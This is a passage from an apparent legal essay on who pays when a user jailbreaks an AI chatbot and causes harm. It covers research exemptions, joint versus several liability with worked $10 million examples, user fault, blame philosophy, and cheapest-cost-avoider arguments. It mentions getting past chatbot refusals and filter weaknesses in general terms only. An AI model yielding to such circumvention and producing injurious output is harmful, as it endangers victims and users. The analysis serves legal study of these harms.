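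### Protecting good-faith research

A rule that punished every jailbreak would also punish people who look for weaknesses in order to report them. Henderson and Lemley count this among the reasons to leave many AI terms unenforceable. Developers invite some testers but decide who takes part and what those testers may publish. An outsider can examine a subject that the company would rather avoid, but risks a banned account and perhaps a lawsuit if the terms forbid unsolicited testing.

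X brought such a suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose estimate of Grok's sexualised images Baltimore cites in its complaint. X accused the center of breaking X's terms while gathering data for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The case concerned scraping, the automated collection of data from a website. Delaney and O'Brien (2024), in *ACLU, EFF, and Knight First Amendment Institute*, describe scraping as central to research on social media. The ruling does not establish a right to jailbreak chatbots, and even a researcher who wins such a case can spend months defending it.

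The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the hacking law, but companies can still sue them. Developers could promise not to sue or ban researchers who test only their own accounts, avoid harming others and promptly report what they find. A rule based on what people did with the result would exclude most criminals who claimed to be researchers, since someone who sells a working jailbreak or uses the output against a victim would clearly not qualify. A developer's promise also could not make it legal to generate material that the criminal law bans, such as sexual images of children.

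Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI are unlawful. They accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse. It would not affect a victim's own right to sue the jailbreaker.

### Dividing $10 million

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and uses it to injure a stranger. The damages are $10 million, with $4 million for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, and $6 million for non-economic losses such as pain. A jury finds the developer 30 per cent at fault for carelessness and the user 70 per cent at fault.

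Under full joint liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from either the user or the developer. A developer that pays it all can then seek $7 million from the user through a claim called contribution. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so the developer owes $3 million.

California combines the two. Under section 1431.2 of its Civil Code, which voters approved in 1986, defendants in cases based on comparative fault are jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for the rest. The developer owes all of the $4 million and 30 per cent of the $6 million:

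$4 million + (0.3 × $6 million) = $5.8 million

Since its share of the total is $3 million, it can seek the other $2.8 million from the user. The choice between these rules matters most if the user has no money:

| Rule | Developer pays | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint liability | $10 million | Nothing |
| California's rule for negligence | $5.8 million | $4.2 million |
| Several liability | $3 million | $7 million |

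In the warehouse case, the spoiled food is a purely economic loss. Alder, with 20 per cent of the fault, would therefore owe the full $400,000 in California instead of $80,000, and could not recover the difference from Cole, who is bankrupt.

In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that someone who deliberately injures another person cannot use the state's rule to reduce what they owe. A jailbreaker who meant to cause the injury would owe the full $10 million, although the victim could not collect more than that in total. The careless developer can still benefit from the rule. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California appeals court let a bar with poor security pay only its own share of the non-economic damages after an attack on a customer, even though the attacker had acted deliberately.

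Companies in the same chain of distribution are normally jointly liable for all the harm from a defective product. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), a California appeals court refused to let sellers of a defective bicycle divide the damages among themselves. If a court treated the support assistant as a product, Alder and Birch might be unable to reduce what they owed an injured person by blaming each other.

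Some courts go further and refuse to let a careless defendant subtract a criminal's share of the damages. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man in a shop's car park, and Florida's supreme court would not let the defendants reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. Florida changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but the change does not mention other businesses. Similarly, under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on apportionment (2000), anyone liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is also jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share.

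Section 14 could undo most of the benefit a developer gains by blaming a jailbreaker. It could apply for the same reason as section 449 of the older *Restatement*, because the user's crime is usually the risk the safeguard should have reduced. In a state that followed section 14, the developer would then owe the full $10 million even if the jury put 70 per cent of the blame on the user. The developer could again answer that it had no duty to protect a stranger.

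In Texas, a defendant normally pays only its own share of the damages unless it is more than 50 per cent responsible. If damages were $10 million and the jury found the developer 30 per cent responsible, it would owe $3 million. At 51 per cent, it could have to pay the full $10 million.

### When the injured person is the user

If the user who jailbroke the chatbot is the one injured, the user's fault reduces the award. With the same percentages, a user in California would recover $3 million from the developer. Joint liability makes no difference because no other defendant owes anything.

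In Texas the user would recover nothing, because claimants who are more than 50 per cent responsible cannot recover damages. If the same user were exactly 50 per cent responsible, they would receive $5 million. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, still generally follow the all-or-nothing rule that California abandoned, so deliberate circumvention is much closer to a complete defence there.

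Juries judge minors by what a reasonable child of the same age and experience would do. A 14-year-old who invents a story to get past a refusal may therefore receive a smaller share of the blame than an adult who does the same.

Some courts go further when the defendant's job was to protect people from themselves. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's supreme court refused to reduce a psychiatric patient's damages for a suicide attempt, because the hospital's duty was to prevent it. Families in cases such as *Raine* could argue that a self-harm safeguard has the same purpose. But a chatbot company, unlike a hospital, doesn't have physical custody of the person or know their diagnosis. The comparison is stronger if the company's own systems had repeatedly identified the user as being in danger.

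### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Jury percentages have to add up to 100, so raising the user's share lowers the developer's. In a 2021 article on responsibility, the philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on that person and their connection to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. Concluding that the developer must have behaved better because the user behaved worse would be an example of what he calls the "pie fallacy."

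Suppose Alder ignored a known weakness in its filter and Cole exploited it, causing a $400,000 loss. The loss would not have happened without Cole's act, or if the filter had worked. Each of them made a difference of $400,000, so their contributions add up to twice the loss. Cole's guilt does not change what Alder knew or how cheaply it could have fixed the filter.

This is easy to miss when fault is stated in percentages. In the $10 million case, the jury might reach its 30 and 70 per cent by giving the developer's fault a weight of 3 and the user's a weight of 7. If it then learns that the user planned the crime for months and doubles the user's weight to 14, the developer's share falls from 3 parts in 10 to 3 in 17, or about 18 per cent. Under several liability, the developer now owes about $1.76 million instead of $3 million, although its own conduct was the same.

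Defenders of percentages can reply that even if blame is not a fixed amount, the victim can recover the $10 million only once. A court therefore needs some way to divide the bill, and it would be harsh to charge a slightly careless company as much as a deliberate attacker. This is a good reason to use percentages between the developer and the user, but it does not explain why an innocent victim should go without $7 million when the user is bankrupt. Joint liability avoids that result by paying the victim first and leaving the wrongdoers to divide the cost between themselves.

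The user's conduct sometimes makes the developer less blameworthy. If Cole's disguise was so good that no reasonable filter would have detected it, Alder had less chance to prevent the harm. This excuse depends on what Alder could have done, so a crude lie told with terrible intentions would make Cole more blameworthy without excusing Alder in the same way.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

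Economists often set blame aside and ask which rule would prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. At first sight, that is always the jailbreaker, who can avoid the harm at no cost by choosing not to cause it.

However, liability deters only people who expect to pay. Cole has no money, and a user planning a murder has already accepted the risk of prison. Of the parties a damages award can influence, a developer that can block a known jailbreak in an afternoon may be the one able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This favours holding the developer of a hosted model liable when it leaves a known weakness open, but it is a weaker argument against the developer of an open-weight model.

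The main objection is that the best result may require care from more than one party. Suppose misuse of Birch's assistant causes $1 million of harm a year. Birch could prevent $500,000 of it by checking its customers' identities, at a cost of $50,000. Alder could prevent $600,000 with a $200,000 filter. Together the measures would prevent $900,000. Birch's measure is cheaper, but even with it in place, Alder's filter would prevent another $400,000 of harm for $200,000. A rule that made only Birch liable would give Alder no reason of its own to install the filter.

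Birch could solve this by paying Alder to add the filter, which is realistic between two companies with lawyers and a contract. Alder cannot make the same bargain with the warehouse owner, whom it has never met, or with a jailbreaker who is hiding from it. Courts would also need the figures they usually lack when they apply the Hand formula.
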